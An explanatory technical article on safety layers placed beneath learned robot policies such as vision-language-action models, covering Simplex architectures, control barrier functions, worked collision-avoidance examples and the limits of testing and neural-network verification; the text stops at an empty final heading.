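# Safety layers and control barrier functions beneath learned robot policies

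## What is a safety layer beneath a learned policy?

A safety layer is a part of a robot's control system that sits between the component that chooses movements and the motors that carry them out. It checks each command and passes, changes or replaces it so that the robot keeps to a stated constraint, such as keeping its arm clear of a shelf or slowing when a person comes near. Engineers built safety layers beneath hand-written controllers long before robots used neural networks. The layer matters more beneath a neural network because nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will command in a new scene.

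### What the policy sends down

A policy, or controller, is a rule that turns observations into commands. A learned policy is a rule acquired through training, usually stored in a neural network's weights. It may be trained on recordings of people guiding a robot through a task, or through a robot's own trial and error in simulation. Much recent work concerns the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on top of the cabinet") and outputs robot actions. According to *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a VLA usually uses a vision-language model, the kind of network that can answer questions about a picture, to encode the images and instruction, and a second network, called the action expert, to turn that encoding into a sequence of movements.

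The policy outputs a short list of numbers, which in nearly all of this work specify a position, either the joint angles or the gripper's pose. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, policies output these targets 5 to 50 times a second. Beneath the policy, a stack of feedback loops converts the targets into force. A joint servo, running up to 1,000 times a second, compares the joint's actual position with its target and computes a torque. A faster loop below it sets the motor current that produces the torque.

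The two levels exist because large networks run more slowly than the servos that move the arm. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the servos need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports a wider gap, with most VLAs running 3 to 10 passes per second while industrial controllers need input at least 500 times per second.

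An action chunk is a run of future actions that the policy predicts in one pass, so that the robot always has something to execute while the network computes. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the policy predicts ten actions, the robot carries out five, and a newer chunk then replaces the rest. The number of actions carried out from each chunk is called the execution horizon. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), a longer horizon gives smoother motion and requires fewer passes through the network, but the robot reacts more slowly when something in the room changes. The benchmark *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gives figures for one widely used model, OpenVLA-OFT. At 20 control steps a second, the robot uses one action every 50 milliseconds, but the network runs only once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds.

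A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 64 centimetres in that time. Until the next pass, only the servos respond to a disturbance, and as Zhang and Deng point out, a servo cannot tell intended contact from an obstacle: it pushes harder as the position error grows, until something yields or a limit trips. Wen and colleagues measured a much milder form of the problem in simulation. With a target drifting at just 10 centimetres a second, 100 milliseconds of delay cut one task's success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%, and another's from 86.5% to 74.0%. Those are fumbled objects and not collisions, but one of the two causes they identify, an image already out of date when the arm acts on it, would be there just the same with a hand in the workspace. (The other is that the robot pauses while it waits for the network.)

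### One control cycle

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that places a safety layer between an existing VLA and the robot. The VLA combines the camera image with the instruction to produce the nominal action, which is the command before the safety layer acts on it. In AEGIS, this action consists of a velocity for the gripper, a rate of rotation, and a signal to open or close the fingers.

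The safety layer needs its own estimate of where objects are. A separate vision-language model takes the same instruction and image as the policy and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". An object detector locates the carton in the image, depth cameras convert that part of the image into a 3D point cloud, and the software fits an ellipsoid around the points. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The software uses the gap between the two ellipsoids to compute a single number, h, which is positive as long as they do not touch.

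The layer then checks whether the nominal action would make h fall faster than a chosen limit permits at the present distance. If it would, a small optimisation finds the closest command that respects the limit; otherwise the command goes through unchanged. Suppose the VLA drives the gripper straight at a bowl with the carton halfway along its path. Far from the carton, the layer changes nothing. Near it, the layer reduces the forward speed but leaves any sideways or upward motion alone. The low-level controller turns the resulting command into joint motion and motor current, and the cycle starts again. On the team's real robot, a seven-jointed Franka arm, the VLA ran 15 times a second and the low-level controller 1,000 times.

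In simulation, the layer took 0.356 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, about 1/47 of the time the VLA needed. That figure almost certainly excludes the vision-language model's search for the obstacle, which takes far more computation than the correction. The correction is fast enough to run on every action, including those in the middle of a chunk, when the policy has received no new image. How much this helps depends on whether the layer's measurements are more recent than the policy's.

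### The safe set, and what makes the layer separable

A robot's state at any instant is a list of numbers such as joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of nearby objects. The safe set is the collection of states the robot may be in, usually defined as those where a function like the h above is zero or more. The layer is meant to keep a robot that starts in the safe set from ever leaving it, a property called forward invariance.

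The safe set must exclude more than collisions. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at a wall too fast to turn away. The paper therefore counts a state as safe only if the robot can avoid failure from then on. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes a vehicle that steers wrongly for a fraction of a second and is still on the road, although no later steering can keep it there. If the safe set included such states, the layer could not keep the robot inside it. The set can also be too restrictive. A set containing only states in which the robot stands still, clear of everything, is safe, but a robot confined to it can never move.

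A safety layer is any separable component below the policy that can pass, change or replace the nominal action to keep a stated constraint. Separable means that engineers can specify, test and keep the layer while somebody else retrains or replaces the policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such layers, includes this separation in its definition, and Wabersich and colleagues allow the nominal action to come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human operator. Hu and colleagues attached their layer to a VLA that others had trained, without retraining it.

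By this definition, safety that a laboratory trains into the policy is not a layer. It is stored in the same weights as the skill, so further training can change it. It also usually provides weaker assurance. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety constraints into those a system guarantees, those it satisfies with a stated probability, and those it only encourages. A penalty for collisions during training belongs in the last group.

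In theory, safety can be separated completely from the task. Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter exists which overrides only commands that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and that a policy trained without regard to safety can do its task with this filter as well as safety permits. But the standard exact method for computing this filter stops being practical at about six state variables, and a seven-joint arm has fourteen (an angle and a speed for each joint), even without obstacles. Practical filters use smaller safe sets, so they sometimes block safe movements.

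A safety layer can also cause the policy to fail at its task, which no proof about the layer covers. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle could push the arm into places that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. So when a laboratory swaps the policy and keeps the layer, the constraint still holds if the new policy sends the same kind of command, but the laboratory has to measure the success rate again.

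### Switch, adjust or stop

Safety layers differ mostly in what they do when a command fails the check. Some switch to a simple, trusted backup controller. A monitor hands control to the backup before the robot reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. The Simplex architecture is the classic design. The backup can be crude. Hsu and colleagues describe a mobile robot in an unmapped building whose filter rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a halt inside the space its sensors have already found to be free. Switching is abrupt, though. Wabersich and colleagues tried it on a simulated pendulum while feeding in torques meant to push it past its limits. The pendulum stayed within bounds, but the torque jumped rapidly back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which covered only a small portion of the states the constraints allowed.

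A safety filter in the narrower sense adjusts the command as little as the constraint allows. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes control barrier functions as a widely used tool for building such filters. A control barrier function is a function h for which some available command always keeps h from falling too fast. A small quadratic program, the CBF-QP, then computes the correction. AEGIS works this way. This is smoother than switching because the correction increases gradually as the robot nears the boundary. The hard part is finding a valid h, and Hsu and colleagues report no method for this that works across complex robots.

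The simplest kind of safety layer is a monitor with a stop, which compares a measured quantity with a limit and slows or halts the robot when the quantity reaches that limit. Factories use a version called speed and separation monitoring, in which the permitted speed falls as a person comes closer. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical formula with realistic values: a person approaching at 1.6 metres a second, a robot that reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and a margin of 25 centimetres. With these values, the arm may move towards the person at about 1.4 metres a second from two metres away and at about 0.57 from one metre. Inside roughly half a metre, it may not approach at all. The rule is easy to check, but it can greatly slow the robot's work. In 15,000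 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work beside recorded human movements, the arm finished 41 laps under this rule and 994 under a barrier-function filter, although with the filter it strayed well away from its planned path.

These ideas differ widely in age. Rufus Isaacs studied games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and one family of filters still solves an equation named after him. Oussama Khatib published a real-time obstacle avoidance method for robot arms in 1986. Control barrier functions go back to Wieland and co-workers, and in 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada put them into a quadratic program for a car's adaptive cruise control. RT-2, an early VLA, dates from 2023. In December 2025, Hu and colleagues presented AEGIS as the first system to combine barrier functions with a VLA.

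### Filters in papers and stops on machines

The barrier-function filters in research papers are seldom safety-rated, and certified machines mostly rely on monitors and stops. The proof behind a filter shows that the barrier function h stays at or above zero if the model of the robot is right and the obstacle is where the sensors put it. A safety rating covers how often the hardware and software that perform a function will fail dangerously, and whether they meet a reliability level set by a functional-safety standard. A filter can therefore have an excellent proof and still run on an unrated computer. Parma and colleagues, for example, derived their filter from the separation rules of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, but ran it through ROS 2, a general-purpose robotics framework, on an Ubuntu computer.

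In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) built a safety layer from hardware outside the robot. They set up a work cell for a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, and guarded its open side with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a fail-safe industrial controller. If anyone breaks the beam, the controller orders a stop, and the robot stays put until an operator resets it. The G1 also halts for obstacles that its own laser scanner detects, but the team left that behaviour out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the robot. They also claim no certification for the robot's own part of the ordered stop. An ordinary industrial arm can reach a safe state by losing power, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, so its stop depends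 on the balancing software continuing to work, and that software runs on a computer without a safety rating.

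## Why verify the layer instead of the policy?

Engineers put their verification effort into the layer because they can prove something about it that holds whatever the policy does. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The robot starts in the safe set.
2. From any state in the safe set, and for any nominal action, the layer sends a command that keeps the robot in the safe set until the next check.
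3. The machine and its sensors behave as the layer's designers assumed. The brakes are as strong as the model has them, for instance, and measured distances are right to within a stated error.

It follows that the robot never leaves the safe set, so the constraint holds for every output the policy could give. The proof is by induction over control cycles. The robot begins a cycle in the safe set, and the layer keeps it there until the next cycle begins, for as long as the premises stay true. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action, so it covers a VLA that has mistaken somebody's sleeve for a towel, and even a policy that outputs random numbers. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, verifying safety therefore gets no harder as the policy grows more complex.

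*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup controller only brakes as hard as possible. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, so the rover is safe while that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose the rover can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, the safety layer checks ten times a second, and the rover starts at rest 1.75 metres from a wall. The policy, for whatever reason, constantly demands full throttle. After 1.3 seconds the rover is moving at 1.3 metres per second with 0.905 metres left, and it needs 0.845 metres to stop. After another tenth of a second of throttle, it would be moving at 1.4 metres per second and need 0.98 metres to stop, with only 0.77 left, so the layer rejects the command and brakes. To verify this layer, an engineer has to check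 one formula and one comparison.

Different kinds of evidence support the premises, and none of it requires examining the policy. Mathematical proof shows that the layer's rule is right, and software verification shows that the program follows it. A safety rating covers failures in the hardware and software that run the rule. Measurements of the real machine, such as its braking distance under full load or the error of its distance sensor, support the assumptions about the world. The starting condition is usually the easiest to secure, since the control software can keep the policy from driving the motors until the robot is at rest and clear of obstacles.

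### How long testing alone would take

The obvious alternative is to run the policy and count dangerous events. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its robot causes such an event less than once per million hours. If events happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T hours without an event, the rate is therefore below about 3/T with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The company would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous event.

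To demonstrate a rate of one dangerous event per million hours, the company therefore needs 3 million hours without one. That would take one robot running day and night 342 years, or a thousand robots 125 days. If one dangerous event occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Commercial aviation has a much stricter standard, calling a failure "extremely improbable" at about one per billion flight hours. A thousand robots would need 342 years to demonstrate that rate.

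A large company could perhaps run the 125-day test. But all thousand robots would have to run the same policy throughout, in conditions like the ones customers will meet. If the company retrains every month, each version collects about 730,000 hours, a quarter of what it needs. The old hours are still useful evidence if the new policy behaves much like the old one. But the company would have to solve the original problem again to show that the two behave alike even in events that happen once in a million hours.

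If the policy changes but the layer stays the same, the proof about the layer still holds. The layer is also much easier to stress-test. Nobody can make a policy produce its rarest mistakes on demand, but an engineer can disconnect the policy and send the layer commands to drive into a wall at full throttle, ten thousand times in a row.

Developers have tried shortcuts, such as measuring how much of a network their tests exercise. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such measures provide little evidence about the safety of the whole machine. They cite earlier studies in which tests that activated more neurons did not necessarily find more faults.

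### Why not prove the network safe?

A proof about the policy itself would avoid the waiting, and tools exist that attempt one. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a property the output should have. The tool then tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input for which it fails. Many tools start from the range of possible inputs, compute bounds on the values each neuron can take, and so arrive at bounds on the output. If those bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

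*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on a yearly contest between verification tools and still calls neural network verification an open problem. In one example from the rules, a tool receives a single image of a handwritten digit and has to establish whether any small change to it, up to a set threshold, could alter the network's answer. That is much less than proving that a robot will never hit anybody. The winning tool supports transformers, the type of network on which most VLAs are built, so the architecture alone is not the obstacle.

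Two more serious obstacles are the size of VLAs, which commonly have billions of weights, and their camera input. If a controller receives only a position and a speed, an engineer can write down all the inputs that matter, such as every distance up to two metres combined with every speed up to 1.5 metres a second. Tools such as Verisig and POLAR take a set of states like this, compute every command the controller could give and every state the robot could reach as a result, and repeat. But nobody has a formula for the set of all camera images in which a person is reaching into the workspace. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that none of these tools can be applied directly when the controller's input is a camera image.

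To address this, the paper trains a second network to generate an image from the robot's state, and uses it in place of the camera during the proof. It tests this method on a braking system in the driving simulator CARLA and on three small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. A successful proof covers only the generated images, so someone must still show that the real camera's images are close enough to them. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) also finds few studies that handle camera images directly. Controllers that are easier to verify usually have just a few fully connected layers and receive a state that another component has already estimated.

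Network verification still has many uses. Zheng and colleagues describe a proof for an emergency braking controller trained by trial and error, and they think the methods can handle many networks of the size used for control and perception. But they report severe difficulties with very large general-purpose models, both in scaling the methods and in specifying what to prove. They recommend verifying smaller components whose correct behaviour can be written down, and running the large model beneath a monitor that can take control away from it. Even if someone proved a VLA safe, the proof would cover only one set of weights and would no longer apply after the next round of training.

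### The Simplex architecture step by step

The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s for process control, puts the argument into practice, and aviation now has a standard for unmanned aircraft based on it. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional form, which has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. On the robots discussed here, it is the learned policy. The baseline controller is a simple backup, and a decision module chooses which of the two controls the motors. Engineers verify both the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

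In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes a command. The decision module determines whether the command could, before the next check, put the robot in a state from which the baseline controller might be unable to keep it safe. If so, the baseline controller takes over. Otherwise, the command goes through.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the robot safe. For the rover, these are the states in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the obstacle. The region depends on both the robot and the baseline controller. A controller that could swerve as well as brake could recover the rover from more states, so the decision module would interrupt the policy less often, but the controller would be harder to verify.

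Phan, Grosu and colleagues give several ways to implement the switching condition. The most cautious is to calculate how far the state can move in one control period, shrink the recoverable region by that amount, and switch as soon as the robot leaves the smaller region. If the robot's behaviour is fully predictable, the decision module can instead simulate the proposed command for one period and check where the robot ends up, as in the rover example. If there is some uncertainty, the module has to compute all the states the robot might reach and switch if any are outside the region.

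In the traditional design, the baseline controller then keeps control permanently. That may suit a chemical plant with an engineer on call, but a warehouse robot that switches permanently at the first doubtful command will get little done. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes two ways of returning control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. The light curtain in the Siemens humanoid cell worked this way, holding the robot until an operator reset it.

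### Handing control back

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, automatically returns control to the learned policy after a switch. The decision module can simulate the policy for a number of steps and hand control back only if the policy would not trigger another switch in that time. A rule that needs less computation is to wait until the robot is some distance inside the boundary. If either rule returns control too early, no one is endangered, because the switching condition still applies to every command and will interrupt the policy again.

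The design also retrains the policy while the baseline controller is driving. The policy's commands go to a simulation, and the training procedure penalises any that would have left the recoverable region. The team compared two ways of training a small network to balance a pendulum. In one, the layer replaced each bad command and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command and a penalty. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, networks trained on the replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with the penalty produced none. The pendulum is a very simple system, but the result suggests that a policy can come to depend on a layer that keeps correcting it.

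Retraining a policy while the robot is in use is attractive only because of the safety layer. Without it, each update would give an untested policy full control of the robot.

### Checking a plan instead of the baseline controller

Simplex needs a verified baseline controller, which can be very hard to build for a complicated robot. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In this design, both controllers can be unverified, even neural networks, because the decision module checks a complete plan in every cycle.

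On a robot arm, for example, the policy proposes a command, and the baseline controller builds a plan that begins with that command and then brings the arm to a halt, where it can stay indefinitely. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If no state breaks the constraint, the module stores the plan and the arm carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and the arm continues with the stored plan, which passed an earlier check. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, provided it started with one. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the robot then stays safe whatever the policy or the baseline controller produces, as long as the decision module accepts only plans that remain safe indefinitely.

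A test of the design used simulated F-16s whose neural networks were supposed to steer them clear of one another. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like manoeuvre and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The networks were no better than before and sometimes still gave unsafe commands.

The decision module in this design must do more computation while the robot is running. A traditional module can compare the robot's state with a region that engineers computed beforehand, but this one must predict the robot's motion in every cycle. If it is often too slow, the robot remains safe but spends much of its time carrying out backup plans. Both designs rely on an accurate model of the robot.

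### Where the burden goes

The argument is valid, so any weakness must lie in its premises, and the model of the machine is an obvious one to check. Suppose the rover's brakes have worn and now provide 0.8 metres per second squared instead of the 1 assumed in the proof. The layer still brakes at the same moment as before, at 1.3 metres a second with 0.905 metres left, but the rover now needs 1.06 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about half a metre a second.

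Designers can guard against this by assuming a range of behaviour and proving safety for the worst case in it. If they had assumed braking of 0.8, the layer would have intervened a tenth of a second earlier and the rover would have stopped with 13 centimetres to spare. When the brakes are good, that caution slightly reduces performance. Designers still have to choose the range, and they can confirm that it is wide enough only by measuring real rovers.

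Sensing is the harder problem for robots that work around people. Neural Simplex assumes that the controllers know the robot's full state, and acknowledges that reconstructing a state from partial observations is error-prone. A layer that protects people also needs to know where they are, and that information often comes from a neural network. AEGIS, for example, uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle. The layer then depends on an unverified network, which is what verifying the layer instead of the policy was meant to avoid, though researchers have also built versions of Simplex for perception. The network has an easier job than the policy because it only has to locate things, not decide what to do about them, but the safety guarantee is still only as reliable as the network's output.

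The policy must also be unable to affect the layer except through the nominal action. "Every output" has to include no output, for example when the policy's program gets stuck in a loop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit after which the decision module proceeds without the policy, and separate hardware so that a crash in one program cannot bring down the other. The policy can also affect the layer indirectly, for example by moving an arm in front of the camera that the layer depends on, without breaking any rule.

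*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* asks "who checks the checker?" A second layer that watches the first would itself need checking. Advocates of Simplex prefer to keep the switching logic simple enough for engineers to verify completely. This gets harder when a robot has several layers. Phan, Yang and colleagues describe a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, its mission planner switches to a baseline controller that sends it back to the last charging station. This works only if the return journey uses no more energy than the outward one, which only the navigation system's baseline controller guarantees. Navigation therefore has to switch whenever the planner does. Otherwise, the rover can be stranded even though both baseline controllers are correct. If n layers can each switch, designers have to consider 2ⁿ combinations of controllers, or 1,024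 for ten layers, unless they can break the proof into parts.

The guarantee also covers only the constraint somebody wrote down. A layer that only keeps the gripper away from people won't stop the gripper from spilling a cup of hot tea. Partly for this reason, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns against treating a layer as a substitute for some confidence in the policy. It also advises against adding a layer where a simple controller would do the job, because the layer adds cost and parts that can fail.

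A safe layer also doesn't make a robot useful. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial, because a decision module could reject every plan it receives. They prove separately that the policy keeps full control if it never proposes an unrecoverable command, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. These conditions are demanding, and even when they hold, the policy may be bad at its task.

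Testing is still needed to measure task success, and it does this well. If a robot completes about 90% of its tasks, about 400 independent trials are enough to estimate that rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. A laboratory can repeat those trials after every retraining, which it could never do with 3 million hours of testing.

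## How does a control barrier function prevent a collision?

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe set, and the limit falls to zero at the edge. A filter based on this function can therefore reduce a command that a Simplex decision module would reject.

### From a command to a change in h

The filter needs a model of how commands change the robot's state. Most work on barrier functions uses a control-affine model:

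dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state and u is the command. f(x) is the rate at which the state would change if the command were zero, and g(x) converts the command into an additional rate of change. "Affine" means that doubling u doubles the second term, g(x)u, however complicated f and g are. For a gripper that accepts velocity commands, x is the gripper's position, f is zero, and the position changes at the commanded velocity. For a car, f includes air drag and g divides the wheel force by the car's mass.

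By the chain rule, the function h that defines the safe set changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

where ∇h, the gradient, points in the direction in which h increases fastest. The first term is the change in h that happens whatever the command, and the second is the command's contribution. At any given instant, u is the only unknown on the right-hand side, so the filter can calculate the effect of every possible command with one multiplication and one addition.

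### How fast may h fall?

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe set exactly when dh/dt is zero or more everywhere on the boundary, provided that ∇h isn't zero there. This condition is good for testing a finished controller but poor for designing a filter, because it doesn't restrict what happens in the interior. A filter built on it would leave the policy's commands unchanged until h reached zero and then change them abruptly.

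According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the first definition of a control barrier function required that every point in the safe set have some command that keeps h from decreasing. Under that rule, a robot could never move closer to an obstacle than it already was, so a gripper that had backed away from a carton could not return.

The modern condition, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) develop in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, lies between the two:

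dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero, and it increases with h. The inequality therefore lets h fall quickly far inside the safe set but not at all at the boundary, where it reduces to Nagumo's condition. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

The condition is also no stronger than necessary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues state that if some controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded safe set, then h meets the condition on that set for some choice of α, again provided that ∇h isn't zero on the boundary.

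### Why h cannot cross zero

The simplest choice is to multiply h by a positive constant, also written α, so the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) calls this the standard choice for robot arms controlled by velocity. With this choice, the proof of safety takes only a few lines.

Consider the product h(t)e^(αt). By the product rule, its rate of change is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh). The barrier condition says that the part in brackets is never negative, so the product never decreases. It starts at h(0) and therefore stays at or above h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

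h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

An exponential is always positive, so if h starts above zero, it stays above zero. The safety layer is supposed to provide this property, called forward invariance. With α at 2 per second, for example, h halves every 0.35 seconds if the robot closes in as fast as the condition allows.

For other choices of α, *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) gives a short proof by contradiction. If h started at zero or more and later became negative, it would be negative for some stretch of time just after it last equalled zero. During that stretch −α(h) would be positive, so the condition would force h to rise, and h cannot become negative by rising from zero.

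The same reasoning applies to a robot that starts slightly outside the safe set, perhaps because a sensor was noisy or the model slightly wrong. The condition then requires h to increase, and with the linear choice the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). Ames, Coogan and colleagues stress this practical advantage. The earliest modern barrier functions used quantities such as 1/h, which become infinite at the boundary and so provide no usable constraint once a robot has crossed it.

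Both proofs assume that the condition holds at every instant, whereas a real filter updates at intervals.

### The smallest correction

Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter has to choose one. The CBF-QP chooses the command u closest to the nominal action u_nom:

minimise |u − u_nom|², subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraint is linear. With one constraint and no limits on the command, a formula gives the answer without a solver.

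Write a for the vector ∇h·g(x), which gives the effect of each part of the command on dh/dt. Write s for the shortfall, the amount by which the nominal action misses the required rate:

s = −α(h) − (∇h·f(x) + a·u_nom)

If s is zero or negative, the nominal action already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it unchanged. If s is positive, the filter must add a correction that raises dh/dt by at least s. A correction of a given length raises dh/dt most when it points along a, in which case it contributes |a| times its length. The shortest sufficient correction therefore points along a and has length s/|a|. The whole filter is

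u = u_nom + max(0, s) · a/|a|²

If a is zero, the command has no influence on h at that instant, and the formula would divide by zero. The filter can pass the nominal action in such a state because, if h is a control barrier function, the condition already holds (Molnar and Ames, 2023, *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*).

The correction starts from zero and increases with the shortfall, which is why this filter is smoother than a switch to a backup controller.

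### Worked example: approaching a person

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. The gap between them is d, the minimum gap is 0.1 metres, and the robot takes up any commanded speed u immediately. Then h = d − 0.1. The gap shrinks at speed u, so dh/dt = −u. With α at 2 per second, the barrier condition is −u ≥ −2(d − 0.1), or

u ≤ 2(d − 0.1)

The policy commands a constant speed of 0.5 metres a second. The limit falls to that speed at a gap of 0.35 metres, so the filter first acts there.

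| Gap (m) | Highest approach speed allowed (m/s) | Speed sent to the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

One second after the filter first acts, the gap is 0.134 metres. It keeps shrinking towards 0.1 without reaching it. If the robot starts at 0.08 metres, the limit is −0.04 metres a second, so the filter makes it back away.

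The value of α determines how late and how sharply the filter acts. With α at 2, the robot decelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared, reaching that peak when the filter first acts. With α at 10, the filter does not act until the gap is 0.15 metres, and the robot must then decelerate at 5 metres per second squared. A larger α lets the policy operate closer to people but requires better brakes.

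Now suppose the person walks towards the robot at 0.3 metres a second. This motion belongs in f, because it happens whatever the robot does. The gap shrinks at u + 0.3, so the limit becomes u ≤ 2(d − 0.1) − 0.3. The filter first acts when the gap is half a metre, stops the robot at 0.25 metres, and makes it retreat if the person comes closer. A filter that wrongly treated the person as stationary would not prevent a collision. It would let the robot keep moving forward at gaps where it should be retreating, and when the gap reached zero, the robot would be backing away at only 0.2 metres a second, slower than the person was approaching.

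### Worked example: passing a disc

In two dimensions, the filter can also distinguish approach from sideways motion. In this example, the obstacle is a disc of radius 0.5 metres centred at the origin, and the robot is a point just to its left, at (−0.6, 0). The policy commands a velocity of (0.5, 0.3) metres per second, mostly towards the disc and partly upwards. α is again 2 per second.

1. The barrier function is the distance to the disc's edge, so h = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
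2. The gradient points directly away from the disc: ∇h = (−1, 0). The robot accepts velocity commands, so f is zero and a is the same vector.
3. Under the nominal action, h would change at (−1)(0.5) + (0)(0.3) = −0.5 metres a second.
4. The condition allows h to fall at no more than 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres a second, so the shortfall is 0.3.
5. The correction is 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (−0.3, 0), and the filter returns (0.2, 0.3).

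The filter has removed only the excess approach speed and left the upward motion unchanged. A tenth of a second later the robot is at (−0.58, 0.03), where the direction away from the disc tilts slightly upwards. The same calculation now gives a velocity of about (0.18, 0.32), so the correction now pushes the robot up as well as back. Repeating the calculation steers the robot over the top of the disc without a planned path.

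The result also depends on how the designer writes h. The function x² + y² − 0.25 describes the same disc, but with α still at 2 the filter would return (0.18, 0.3) at the starting point. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that, in general, how often a filter intervenes depends on the form of the barrier and the design of the filter as well as the size of the safe set.

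### Robots that cannot change speed at once

Both examples are easy cases because the command sets the robot's velocity directly. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns that some published demonstrations of safe robot policies use only systems like these. If a robot can stop instantly, a crude rule that forbids it to enter the obstacle would also prevent the collision. The barrier function makes the approach smoother, but the robot stays safe mainly because it can stop instantly.

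A heavier machine needs an h that includes speed. Ames, Xu and colleagues use the example of a car's adaptive cruise control, which commands the force at the wheels. If h were only the distance D to the car ahead, dh/dt would contain the two cars' speeds but not the force, so no command could immediately affect it. They instead use h = D − 1.8v, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, so that dh/dt includes the car's acceleration, which the wheel force controls. The 1.8 comes from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour.

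In the simulation, the car starts at 18 metres a second, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10, with its cruising speed set to 22. It reaches 22 while the road ahead is clear enough, then slows to match the speed of the car in front, and h stays positive throughout. But the car exceeds typical comfort limits on acceleration, because nothing in the program limits the wheel force. The team then had to construct a more complicated h that accounts for limited braking.

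Designers of robot arms often avoid some of this work by filtering velocity commands and relying on the servos to follow them. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* cites a theorem that the guarantee still holds if the servos' tracking error shrinks exponentially and designers reduce the safe set to allow for that error. The choice of α also matters. In a simulation in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2020), a robot that had to accelerate towards each filtered velocity stayed clear of the obstacles with α at 0.5 and at 1, but not at 2.

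### Several obstacles

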